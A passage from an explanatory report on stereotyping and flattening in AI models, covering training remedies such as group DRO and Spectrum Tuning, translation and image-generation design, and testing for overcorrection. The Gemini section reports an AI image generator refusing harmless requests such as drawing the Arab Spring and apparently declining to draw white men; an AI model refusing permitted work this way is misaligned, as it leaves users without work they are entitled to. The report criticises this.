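The largest gap in this evidence is how long the effects last. Kay and colleagues tested people on the page after the pictures, and Vlasceanu and Amodio tested them straight after a single viewing. The longest follow-up in these experiments came after three days and used the disputed timed test. Glickman and Sharot say that more research is needed to find out whether the effect lasts. People see such pictures repeatedly in ordinary life, so many small effects could add up, but they also meet actual engineers and nurses, which could correct the impression the pictures give.

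The experiments on belief also concentrate on gender and jobs, and their participants were mostly American. None tested whether years of snowy pictures make foreigners think of Finland as a winter resort, or whether Egyptians come to see their own country differently. The studies of flattening examined only the pictures, not their effects on viewers, and the belief experiments used a different kind of picture.

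Small average effects may hide important ones. Chien and Danks point out that a slight drop in each person's likelihood of applying for a job might not justify action for any one person, but could matter a great deal across an entire group. Conversely, one person can give up on a career while the group's average hardly moves. To detect both kinds of effect, a study would need a large sample and repeated measurements of the same people.

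A company could run such a study more easily than outside researchers could. It could randomly assign consenting users to either its usual image generator or a version with a less stereotyped rewriter, then survey both groups after six months about the places and professions they had requested pictures of. To avoid tiring people with questionnaires, the company might survey them only at the beginning and the end, and in between track behaviour such as which pictures they keep. The survey should also include people who see the pictures without having requested them, because an illustration one user makes for a schoolbook can reach thousands of readers.

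## Choosing remedies in data and training

Most remedies address a single cause and can do damage when the cause is something else. If an audit shows that a model was trained on too few pictures from a region, the obvious remedy is to collect more of them. But more data in the same proportions would not help a model that rates a phrase for two communities when its input doesn't identify which one is asking.

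### Adding data or adding weight

More data from a group helps when the model has had too few examples to learn what the group's pictures or sentences look like. An easier substitute is to show the model its existing examples from that group more often. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues tested this on three tasks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). In one, a network had to tell blond hair from dark hair in celebrity photographs. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures showed blond men, so the network could do well by treating a man's face as a sign of dark hair.

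Sampling training examples equally from every combination of gender and hair colour raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 47.8 to 83.3 per cent, and average accuracy fell by only 2 points. On another task, deciding whether one sentence contradicts another, equal sampling slightly lowered both worst-group and average accuracy. The network apparently learned the rarest group's examples but learned the others less well.

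New data costs more than resampling. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) describe a project at Meta that paid people in five countries $28 to $90 an hour to compare chatbot answers. The team wanted annotators who matched each country's users of generative AI. People over 55 needed help with the software by video call, and 69 per cent of the Indian annotators were men. The instructions were in English, which probably kept out people with less schooling. A second round of recruitment let the team build subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education.

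### Training for the worst-off group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, trains a model to minimise the worst-off group's loss instead of the average:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;L_g(\theta)$$

Here θ is the model's parameters and *L_g* is its loss on group *g*. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) gives a reason to distrust the average. Each group's share of a data set reflects how the data were collected, and that share may change later. In the paper's medical example, the shares reflect which tests doctors happened to order.

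The training works like this:

1. The developer labels every training example with its group. The model doesn't receive these labels, and nobody needs them once the model is in use.
2. Every group starts with the same weight.
3. The program measures the model's loss on a batch of examples from each group.
4. It multiplies each group's weight by *e*^(η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescales the weights to add up to 1.
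5. It adjusts the parameters to reduce the weighted loss and goes back to step 3.

Suppose two groups each have a weight of 0.5, their losses are 0.2 and 1.2, and η is 0.5. The weights become 0.38 and 0.62, so the next adjustment depends more on the second group. If that group's loss stays higher, its weight keeps growing.

Group DRO may not help on its own, because a large network can memorise its training examples. Every group's training loss then falls to nearly zero, leaving no worst-off group to favour. In the hair-colour task, ordinary training and group DRO both scored 41.1 per cent on the worst-off group when the network could memorise the pictures. With a much stronger penalty on large parameters, group DRO scored 86.7 per cent and ordinary training scored 37.8 per cent.

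The table gives the results after Sagawa and colleagues tuned the settings of all three methods. The bird task used photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water.

| Task | Accuracy | Ordinary training (%) | Equal sampling (%) | Group DRO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour | Average | 94.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| | Worst-off group | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| Type of bird | Average | 97.0 | 95.1 | 93.5 |
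| | Worst-off group | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| Contradicting sentences | Average | 82.8 | 81.2 | 81.4 |
| | Worst-off group | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

For pictures, equal sampling gets most of the benefit and is simpler, so it seems sensible to try it first.

These tasks had at least 56 examples in the smallest group. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tried several methods with eight pictures per minority group for training and two for choosing the settings. They found this an unreliable way to choose settings, as would be expected when a group's measured accuracy can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent. They also point out that group DRO needs a group label on every example, which developers rarely have.

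The method that worked most consistently in their tests needs no group labels. A program alters a picture until the classifier's answer changes, and a person or a trusted model checks whether it should have changed. If only an irrelevant feature is different, the altered picture is added to the training data with its original label. This can supply examples for a group that has none. But if the feature is gender, the altered pictures will reflect whatever the program treats as male features, which could reintroduce a stereotype.

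Group DRO also works poorly when many of a group's labels are wrong. If a quarter of them are wrong, the group's loss stays high whatever the model does, so the method keeps giving that group weight that could have helped another.

Researchers have adapted the method to language models, but the groups they use are often not communities. In *RobustDebias* (2026), a group can be all the sentences with gendered words, and in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026), it is a level of difficulty. Group Robust Preference Optimization, a version by Ramesh and colleagues described in *FinRegQA-EU* (2026), applies the worst-group loss to human preferences. It shares the abbreviation GRPO with a different, more common training method.

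### Giving the model the context

When the right answer differs between communities, as in the politeness example, the simplest remedy is to put the community in the input.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* tested this with two American surveys and the World Values Survey. Each prompt described a group by characteristics such as country, age, sex and education, then gave a question and its possible answers. The researchers calculated how often two of the model's answers were the same and how often two real respondents in that group gave the same answer, then took the ratio of the two rates. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as people's do.

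Three of the four models started with typical ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, and all three did worst on the World Values Survey, the only survey that covers more than one country. After training on about 3,000 answers, all four models had typical ratios within 10 per cent of 1 on every survey. Training on fewer answers could move the ratio further from 1. For the model that started closest to 1, the ratio rose as high as 2.22 before falling back.

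The ratio measures variety, not correctness. If 70 per cent of a group agrees with a statement but 70 per cent of the model's answers disagree with it, the ratio is still 1, so a developer should also check the distance between the two sets of answers.

Adding context may help less than expected without this kind of training. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) gave models examples from one source, such as a person's earlier survey answers, and had them predict the next one. Ordinary instruction-tuned models were significantly less accurate than their base models in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in seven.

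The loss of accuracy could be small. On the World Values Survey, the tuned version of Google's Gemma 3 predicted 40.4 per cent of answers correctly, and the base model 42.1 per cent. But the tuned model's probabilities were off by an average of 22 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the base model. The tuned model can have the right context and still give a wrong answer with great confidence. If a model rates people less favourably because of their dialect or caste name, adding that context is the wrong remedy.

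### Separate models and small groups

A developer could instead train a separate model for each community, so that one community's answers can't influence another's. But small communities often have too little data to train a completely separate model.

Developers can also pool the data partially. In the example with 100 politeness ratings, ten of them from the smaller community, pooling everyone's ratings lowered that community's expected squared error from 0.40 to 0.24. Giving 42 per cent of the weight to the smaller community's average and 58 per cent to the larger one's lowers the error to 0.17. With 10,000 ratings in the same proportions, the best weight on the smaller community's own average rises to about 98 per cent. But the best weights depend on how far apart the communities are, which the developer has to estimate from the same scarce data.

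Neural networks allow a similar compromise. A developer can keep one shared model and train a small set of extra parameters for each community, or retrain only the last layer. Delzer and Bender describe a related method that retrains the last layer on a dataset with equally many examples from each group. The method assumes that the rest of the network has already learned the useful features but gives them too little weight. The smallest group limits the size of the dataset. If there are four groups and the smallest has eight pictures, the dataset can have only 32.

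The most ambitious version of a separate model is a locally built language model, which a company or public body trains mainly on text from its own country or in its own language. This training doesn't automatically improve local representation. If the developer then tunes the model on sample answers from an American chatbot, this may reintroduce that chatbot's defaults. A model could also answer quiz questions about Indonesian wedding customs correctly and still describe the same wedding every time.

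An evaluator would need to compare the model with a general one of similar size, in the same language and on open-ended requests, to find out what the local data contributed. Keeping the language the same matters because the Meta team found that some general-purpose models gave more traditional answers in Hindi than in English, without local retraining. The survey experiment is indirect evidence that local data helps, since answers from the World Values Survey corrected the lack of variety in general models. But picking an answer from a list is much easier than writing a story set in the country, so the experiment is weak support for building a whole model locally.

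### Keeping annotators' disagreement

Where the majority of annotators regularly outvotes one community, the cheapest remedy is to stop deleting the votes. When seven of ten annotators call a phrase offensive, the developer can train the model on the split, using the loss

$$-\bigl[0.7\log p+0.3\log(1-p)\bigr]$$

where *p* is the model's probability for "offensive". The loss is smallest at *p* = 0.7, so the model does best by reporting the disagreement. With the majority label, it would do best by pushing *p* towards 1.

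The split doesn't show who disagreed, so the developer should also record each annotator's community and train the model to predict votes using that information. Training on split votes didn't close the accuracy gap in the HateXplain experiment, but the test still counted the majority label as correct, so the result is only weak evidence against keeping the votes.

The main drawback is that several people have to judge the same item. Meta's project collected 233,319 comparisons of chatbot answers, but only 2,582 prompts have ten or more annotators. For 44 per cent of the comparisons, annotators also explained their choice in writing, which can help to distinguish a considered objection from a careless click.

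### Candidate answers that are too alike

Keeping every vote from annotators doesn't help if they had nothing to disagree about. Song (2026) points out in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* that preference training can use only the answers that somebody sampled.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular one. If all the candidate replies are secular, a religious annotator still has to choose one, and the choice doesn't show whether they would have preferred a religious reply.

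To see how often this happens, the team surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers that differed on two scales from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41 per cent of people's scores fell within the models' range.

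Asking a model for four separate answers doesn't add much variety. If it gives a traditional answer 4 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one of the four is traditional is 1 − 0.96⁴, or about 15 per cent, which is also the average the researchers measured. Raising that chance to 60 per cent would take 23 answers, more than anyone would want to read and compare.

One proposed remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. To implement it, researchers asked a model for four answers at once, as in verbalized sampling, and told it that the answers should "represent diverse values". The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 per cent, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30 to 53 per cent, although the instruction named neither kind.

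The team then tested whether the candidates affected what a model could learn. They took prompts from PRISM, an existing collection of human preferences, and prepared three sets of candidates. An automated judge picked the candidate that best fitted a given value, and the team trained models on those choices. The table shows how often the judge preferred answers from Llama 3.3 70B after direct preference optimisation to answers from the original model. A figure of 50 per cent means training made no difference.

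| Value to learn | Separate answers from one model (%) | Separate answers from 21 models (%) | Negatively correlated answers from one model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49.8 | 52.9 | 81.6 |
| Secular-rational | 51.0 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| Survival | 58.1 | 60.0 | 85.2 |
| Self-expression | 59.0 | 61.5 | 87.1 |

Deliberately varied answers from one model were therefore more useful than independent answers from 21 models. The paper reports improvement for every method and value, but its results include an exception. When the researchers gave a smaller Llama examples of survival answers in its prompt, without retraining it, negatively correlated candidates did worse than those from the 21 models (42.8 against 49.4 per cent).

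The same judge chose the training answers and scored the results. That is a fair way to test whether a model can learn a preference, but it doesn't show that real users liked the new answers better. The researchers also call their positive result weaker than the negative one, because they tested only two scales of values.

They used the method to build Community Alignment, the public data set of the 233,319 comparisons. Its 3,603 annotators worked in five countries during 2025, and 66 per cent of the comparisons are in languages other than English. A developer elsewhere could reuse the sampling method but would have to collect new preferences, since a data set from Brazil and India doesn't contain the views of people in Kenya.

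### Training for a distribution

Some models can describe the right mix of answers but don't produce it. Sorensen and colleagues address this with Spectrum Tuning, which changes the training examples. Each example contains a description of a task followed by many answers from the same source, and the model learns to predict the answers. Their order is random, so the model can't predict which will come first and does best by matching its probabilities to the distribution of the real answers. For each later answer, it does best by adjusting its probabilities based on the earlier ones.

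The researchers drew on more than 40 data sources and tested the models on sources not used in training. One of these was GlobalOpinionQA, which contains answers to opinion questions from people in many countries. The table gives the distance between the models' mix of answers and people's, where 0 means the two are identical.

| Model | Base model | Ordinary instruction tuning | Spectrum Tuning |
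|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

Most of the gain from Spectrum Tuning comes from avoiding the damage that ordinary tuning does. Over seven data sets and three models, it did better than the base model in ten comparisons, equally well in ten and worse in one. When asked 100 times for something with many valid answers, the Gemma version produced 40.5 different valid ones on average, compared with 6.2 for the ordinary tuned version. However, models tuned this way are less capable assistants. They generally do worse on standard tests than ordinary tuned models and often ignore requests such as "in five words".

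Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, change the reward instead. Their program collects a group of answers to the same prompt, 64 in their main experiments, and rewards an answer if the others in the group give it too rarely. If *q*(*x*) is the target share of answer *x* and *p̂*(*x*) is its share among the other 63 answers, the reward is

$$A=2\,\bigl(q(x)-\hat{p}(x)\bigr)$$

Suppose the target is 70 per cent A and 30 per cent B, and the model answers A 60 times and B 4 times. Each A gets about −0.47 and each B about +0.50, so training makes B more common.

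Arabi and colleagues tested this on a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. Training removed 80 to 92 per cent of the error when a prompt stated a country's mix of opinions, or the colours of balls in an urn, and asked for one draw. It removed 61 to 72 per cent on a book-preference task that the model had not trained on. The model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by 2.1 points. Training took one to three hours on a single graphics processor, so computing time is hardly an obstacle at this size.

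The formula can't correct a complete collapse. If all 64 answers are A, each gets the same reward of −0.6. The training method then subtracts the group's average reward, which leaves every answer with zero, so the model learns nothing. A missing answer has to appear at least once before the reward can make it more common, so a model as collapsed as GPT-4o was on the 70/30 test would probably need some training on sample answers first. The method also needs a finite list of possible answers, which rules out stories and, for now, most descriptions of people.

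### Matching the average without matching the people

A model can match a survey's percentages perfectly and still flatten a group. Suppose the same 60 per cent of a community agrees with each of two statements. A model that matches each percentage separately would produce, out of 100 invented members, only 36 who agree with both statements. Another 48 would agree with just one, a combination that no real member holds. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites Bisbee and colleagues, who found this sort of failure in practice when invented respondents matched overall statistics but not the variation between individuals.

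National averages have the same problem on a larger scale. In Meta's survey, people's preferences among answers varied mostly within countries and little between them. A chatbot that gave every Indian user the typical Indian answer would treat those users as alike, which can lead to stereotypes.

This is a good argument against using averages as the target, but a weaker one against using data about people at all. Spectrum Tuning trains on sequences of answers from one person, so the model can learn which opinions go together. Community Alignment has a median of 26 conversations per annotator, so a model could learn which preferences go together in a similar way. Neither resolves Engelmann and Susser's objection that an accurate portrayal can still keep people in a lower position. If a survey records contempt for a group, a model that matches the survey will reproduce the contempt, so the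 developer has to decide whether matching is the right aim.

### A first remedy for each symptom

| What the audit found | First remedy to try |
|---|---|
| More errors for one group, although the input contains everything the model needs | Collect more examples from the group or sample it more often, then try group DRO with strong regularisation |
| The same input has different right answers in different communities | Give the model the community as an input, with a shared model and a small add-on for each community |
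| The model uses gender or dialect as a shortcut | Retrain the last layer on balanced groups, or use group DRO |
| The majority of annotators keeps outvoting the same community | Keep individual votes and a record of who cast them |
| Preference training has no effect on whose values the answers reflect | Collect new preferences on negatively correlated candidates |
| The model can describe the right mix but gives one answer | Train for the distribution, or ask for several answers at once if retraining isn't possible |
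| No available label fits the person or object | Change the labels before retraining anything |

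## Choosing what a product does when context is missing

Retraining can't supply a fact that the user left out. The Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" can mean "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor", because Turkish uses the same pronoun for men and women. When the context is missing, a product can ask the user, offer several answers, or give one answer and state the assumption behind it. It can also infer the context from what it knows about the user, vary its answers automatically, or decline to classify the person.

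### Two translations instead of one

When a Turkish sentence didn't specify gender, Google Translate used to choose one for the user, using "he" for a doctor and "she" for a nurse (Johnson, 2020, *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate*). In December 2018, Google began to show both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor".

The difficulty was knowing when to do this. Google Research's *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate* estimated that about 10 per cent of Turkish queries could take either gender. Some, such as "Biliyor mu?" ("does he know?" or "does she know?"), contain no pronoun to search for. The first version used a classifier to find the ambiguous queries, then produced the two translations separately. These often differed in more than gender, so Translate failed to show both for up to 40 per cent of eligible queries.

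Google's 2020 redesign works in a different order:

1. Translate the sentence once, as before.
2. Check whether a gender-neutral original has produced a gendered translation.
3. If it has, use a second model to rewrite the translation in the other gender.
4. Show both versions only if gender is the sole difference between them.

Google used this method to translate Turkish, Finnish, Hungarian and Persian into English, and added double translations from English to Spanish at the same time. Johnson counts a translation as biased whenever the system picks a gender that the original leaves open. By that measure, the redesign removed at least 90 per cent of the bias for Finnish, Hungarian and Persian, and 95 per cent for Turkish, up from 60 per cent in the first version.

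The feature still has limited coverage. According to Google's help page, Translate gives both forms for single words in "several languages" and for short phrases and sentences in fewer, but the page doesn't list the languages. Translate supports almost 250 languages and more than 60,000 pairs, according to Google's anniversary post of April 2026, so it presumably still gives only one translation for most pairs. The feature also offers only masculine and feminine forms, although English could often avoid the choice with "they".

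In *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026) had 15 systems give a single translation for each of 1,827 Basque sentences. Basque has no grammatical gender, while Spanish and French usually require one for an occupation. Compared with employment statistics for the Basque Country, every system favoured masculine forms. Women make up 96.5 per cent of housekeepers there, but the masculine form appeared about 24 times as often as men's share of the job would predict, which works out at roughly 85 per cent of the Spanish translations. Nurse was the only occupation that several systems consistently made more feminine than the workforce, and the difference was small.

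Grammar explains some of this, because Spanish and French use the masculine when gender is unspecified. The researchers also used Google Translate's developer interface, so the test doesn't show whether someone using the website would have seen both forms.

Chatbots haven't solved the problem either. Oprea (2025), in *Gender Resolution in Google Translate and ChatGPT*, compared the two products on 175 sentences. ChatGPT offered alternatives more often, but its main answers, much like Translate's, tended to be masculine.

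A product can also lose context that the user did supply. AlgorithmWatch's *Female historians and male nurses do not exist* reported that Google Translate dropped the gender of female historians and male nurses when translating between European languages, and blamed Google for optimising its translations for English. Offering two translations would hide this fault without fixing it, because the original text already specified the gender.

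### Stating the assumption and asking

When Translate shows both forms, it puts the message "Translations are gender-specific" above them. When it can show only one, it may warn that gender-specific translations are limited. This warning is an easy way to state an assumption, even where the system can't produce the alternative. But it helps only the person at the screen, because someone who copies the sentence into a letter won't copy the warning with it.

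In February 2026 Google added a more conversational feature. Sheets (2026), in *Get more context and understand translations more deeply with new AI-powered updates*, describes alternatives that come with advice on when to use each, and an "ask" button through which users can describe their situation. The feature started in the United States and India. It relies on the user to realise that something is missing. A product that asks a clarifying question first avoids this, but it interrupts people who don't care about the answer. The interruption seems worthwhile when the answer would change the result a great deal and a mistake would be hard to spot, as in a translation into a language the user can't read.

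### Leaving the label off

A product can decline to classify, as Google's Cloud Vision did in 2020 when the company removed the labels "man" and "woman". The company told VentureBeat that "a person's gender cannot be inferred by appearance", and that the labels therefore conflicted with its principle against creating unfair bias. Scheuerman, whose audit of such services had appeared a few months earlier, welcomed the change but also thought Google was trying to set itself apart from competitors.

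After the change, a picture library that relied on those labels could no longer use them to find photographs of women, or to notice that it had hardly any. Declining is easiest to justify when the input can't contain the answer. Google's block on the word "gorilla" in its Photos app is harder to justify this way, because a photograph usually shows whether it contains a gorilla.

### What Gemini drew in February 2024

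An image generator can't leave a person's appearance unspecified so easily. Google added a feature for generating images of people to its Gemini chatbot at the start of February 2024, and within three weeks users were posting strange results on X. AP described pictures of a Black woman as a US founding father and of Black and Asian people as Nazi-era German soldiers, though it could not verify the prompts behind them. Other users found that Gemini seemed to refuse to draw white men. Some accused it of anti-white bias, and Elon Musk, who owns X and a rival AI company, amplified the complaints.

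On 22 February Google stopped Gemini from drawing people. The next day a senior vice-president explained why in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want everyone to be of one ethnicity. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. When AP tested Gemini that day, it declined to draw the Arab Spring, the George Floyd protests or Tiananmen Square.

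Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, called the result "totally unacceptable" in a letter to staff (Hetzner, 2024, *Sundar Pichai blasts Google staff for offending customers with Gemini AI bias*). Co-founder Sergey Brin blamed it mostly on "not thorough testing", according to Fortune (2024).

Raghavan doesn't say in his post where in the system Google did the tuning. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* attributes the pictures to prompt revision meant to add diversity, and notes that OpenAI's DALL-E 3 had done the same. The article also gives good reasons for the practice. The training pictures reflect the biases of the culture that produced them, and the chatbot often has no information about who is asking or whom they expect to see.

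So the aim was reasonable, but it was a mistake to generalise it. The rule suits a request for dog walkers, which leaves their race open. It was also applied to German soldiers of the 1930s, even though the prompt gave enough context to nearly settle their race. This is close to what Birhane and colleagues object to in models that apply one representation to everything, although here the single representation was a policy that people had added to correct a stereotype.

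The pictures could also be harmful in themselves. A picture of a racially mixed Nazi army plays down the regime's racism, and one of a Black founding father hides the exclusion of Black people from power. Both meet the test for erasure more clearly than the wedding pictures do, because there is an identifiable unjust pattern and an obvious better picture. If Gemini refused to draw white people when users asked for them, it failed to portray a group on request, which is a fault whichever group it is.

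Users might have caught the problem sooner if Gemini had told them what it was doing. Urman and colleagues note that people usually can't switch off prompt revision. Gemini could have stated its assumption in a line under the picture, saying that it had varied the people's race, and included a button to undo the change.

### When equal treatment is the mistake

Errors like Gemini's also occur in text. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, report that Claude described military fitness requirements as the same for men and women, and that Gemini suggested Benedict Cumberbatch to play the last emperor of China. They argue that fairness research has come to treat any difference between groups as unfair. They reviewed 37 earlier fairness tests for language models and found that a model could pass 32 of them by ignoring groups altogether.

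To measure the opposite ability, which they call difference awareness, they built eight benchmarks of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. Four are descriptive, with answers based on law or statistics. For instance, a synagogue hiring an executive director may restrict its search to Reform Jews. The other four are normative, with answers that depend on values. One asks whether a Lakota or a white American should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume contest. In each benchmark, half the questions call for treating two groups differently and half for treating them alike.

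Let *A* be the number of questions in the first half that the model gets right, and *W* the number in the second half where it wrongly picks out a group. The two scores are

$$\text{DiffAware}=\frac{A}{1000},\qquad \text{CtxtAware}=\frac{A}{A+W}$$

DiffAware (difference awareness) measures how often the model recognises a difference that matters. CtxtAware (contextual awareness) measures how far the model differentiates between groups only when it should. Neither is enough alone. A model that nearly always answers "no difference", with *A* = 50 and *W* = 10, scores 0.05 on DiffAware and 0.83 on CtxtAware. A model that always picks out a group, and chooses correctly whenever there is a correct choice, scores 1 on DiffAware and 0.5 on CtxtAware.

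Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. The two that did best on established fairness tests, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, scored at least 0.95 on those tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better CtxtAware scores but no better DiffAware scores. Instructions to be unbiased lowered DiffAware scores in nearly every case. With these instructions, a model that had correctly said women were over-represented in an occupation could wrongly say that neither sex was. Instructions to notice differences raised DiffAware scores but lowered CtxtAware scores.

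The descriptive results are more persuasive than the normative ones. A company that opposes affirmative action, for example, would reject the answer key of one normative benchmark. Wang and colleagues accept this and advise users to choose the benchmarks that fit their purpose and not to average them. At least half the benchmarks are also specific to the United States.

The low scores may not mean that models lack the ability. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suggest that models fall back on equal treatment because it is easier than working out which differences matter and what follows from them. In their method, the model first decides whether the situation justifies treating the groups differently, and then answers. They compared this with four other ways of prompting on the four normative benchmarks, using ten models, including recent ones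 such as GPT-5.6 Luna. Their method had the highest DiffAware score in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark.

That count covers only DiffAware, which a model can raise by singling out groups more often. The second step is also unreliable, because correcting the model's first decision sometimes failed to improve its final answer or made it worse. Still, the same split would suit an image generator, which could decide whether the request already determines who should appear before adding variety.

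### Guessing from who is asking

Platformer suggested personalising chatbots in the longer term. In February 2024, Gemini's answers did not use what Google knew about a user's location or gender, while OpenAI had just given ChatGPT a memory for details such as a user's profession and city. Engelmann and Susser describe generative systems that now infer users' demographics, goals and moral commitments to tailor their answers.

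Guessing the missing context from clues about the user can replace one stereotype with another. Suppose 70 per cent of the users with a certain surname who ask for "a wedding" want a Hindu one. A product that always draws a Hindu wedding for that surname pleases most of them but treats the other 30 per cent as exceptions. It replaces a single default for everyone with a default for each group, which still flattens the differences within the group. The guess can also be irrelevant, because people often ask for pictures of somebody else. A teacher in Ohio who wants a wedding picture for a lesson about Lagos doesn't want an Ohio wedding. The clue itself can also trigger a prejudice in the model, as African American English did in Hofmann and colleagues' tests.

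Privacy is a separate objection, and it applies even when the guess is right. To draw a Hindu wedding when the user hasn't asked for one, the product must infer the user's likely religion and act on it. The user may never have disclosed their religion, and the picture may reveal it to anyone else looking at the screen. A country the user chose in the settings, or a place mentioned earlier in the conversation, is much safer to use than a surname. The product should show which detail it relied on and let the user change it.

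### Who decides, and what better pictures leave alone

Someone has to judge which requests leave the answer open, and people who know a setting will often judge differently from those who don't. The Basque study shows what such people change. Researchers at the University of the Basque Country had GPT-4o translate an English test, then corrected the sentences, compiled a glossary of 78 occupations (some had no Basque equivalent), and replaced foreign currencies, units and emergency numbers. They also dropped the original task, which depends on "he" and "she", and compared translations with local employment figures instead.

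They compared Latxa, a version of Meta's Llama that the university's language centre adapted to Basque, with Llama models of the same size. In translations into Spanish, the genders Latxa chose correlated more strongly with the employment figures than Llama's did, at 0.41 against 0.22 for the large versions and 0.27 against 0.07 for the small ones. Local training therefore helped, but Latxa still favoured the masculine.

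The Basque researchers were experts revising their own test, which differs from a company consulting the people its product portrays. *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities* (Smith, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) cites examples of such consultation, including a project in which Black adults helped design mental-health chatbots and another that held community workshops on speech technology. It also cites scholars who warn that participation is not enough without a commitment to change the structures around it. Unlike the Basque researchers, a community panel has no power to change an image generator unless the company agrees beforehand on what the panel can alter or delay.

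A deeper criticism is that better depiction leaves the underlying inequality in place. Smith and colleagues compared 91 research papers on generative AI and Black communities with 28 news articles, opinion pieces and reports. The public texts traced harm to history and institutions, while the papers mostly attributed it to the data set and proposed a technical fix. Part of this contrast comes from the sample, since the papers were all from computing, where research naturally proposes things a programmer can do. But the criticism still holds, because a company can fix its pictures of nurses without affecting what any hospital pays them.

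This is a reason for a company not to present a more varied image generator as its contribution to equality at work. The pictures are still worth changing, since they affected hypothetical hiring decisions in Vlasceanu and Amodio's experiment.

### One request, six designs

Suppose a user asks an image generator for "a nurse at work" and gives no other detail.

| Option | What the product does | Main drawback |
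|---|---|---|
| Ask | Asks where and when the scene takes place, and whether it matters who the nurse is | Delays users who don't mind |
| Offer several answers | Draws four pictures that differ in the nurse's sex, race and workplace | Costs more, and the user may just take the first |
| State the assumption | Draws a woman in a modern American hospital, with a note saying so and a button to change it | The note disappears when the user shares the picture |
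| Infer the context | Draws a nurse to match the user's apparent country or ethnicity | Guesses at identity, and the nurse may have nothing to do with the user |
| Add variety automatically | Picks the nurse's sex and race at random | Goes wrong when the request settles them |
| Decline to classify | Draws gloved hands adjusting a drip | Useless to someone who wants to show a person |

Offering several pictures works only if the product varies them on purpose. If one nurse in ten is a man and the generator draws each picture independently in that proportion, the chance that a set of four contains no man is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. Including one man in every set avoids this but makes a quarter of the nurses men. That seems acceptable for a set of options, because the user is choosing from them and not reading them as statistics, but the same proportion would be misleading in a chart of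 the nursing workforce.

For most users, the best default is probably four deliberately varied pictures with a short note. Asking the user a question makes more sense when they have mentioned a purpose, such as a schoolbook, where thousands of people will see the chosen picture. If the request specifies a male nurse or a nurse in Manila, the product should draw that.

### Testing for stereotyping and overcorrection

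A product that adds variety everywhere will score well on a test that contains only open requests, which is how a feature like Gemini's could look ready for release. The test needs to include several kinds of request.

| Request | Expected result | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| "A nurse at work", 200 times | A mix of people within limits that the team set beforehand | Stereotyping |
| "A male nurse at work", "a white nurse at work", "a Black nurse at work" | Nearly every picture matches, with equally few refusals for each | Overcorrection |
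| "A US Army nurse in 1944" | Women only, most of them white but not all | Either |
| "A nurse at work", from accounts with different names and countries | No difference that the product doesn't disclose | Stereotyping by inferred identity |

The army nurse is the hardest case because accurate pictures should vary in race but not in sex. The US Army Nurse Corps admitted no men until 1955, but some Black women served in it during the Second World War. A single setting for more or less diversity will therefore always get race or sex wrong.

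Wang and colleagues' two scores adapt easily to this purpose. A tester can give the product 100 requests that leave the person's appearance open and 100 that settle it, then count how often it adds variety. If it does so for 90 of the open requests and 40 of the settled ones, it scores 0.90 for adding variety where it should and 90/130, or 0.69, for adding it only where it should. A product that never adds variety scores 0 on the first measure, and one that always does scores 1 on the first and 0.5 on the second. Refusals need a separate count, because a generator that refuses every historical request makes no historical mistakes. A clean result on 100 requests also doesn't rule out rare errors, just as 50 pictures can't show that a model leaves out a very small group.
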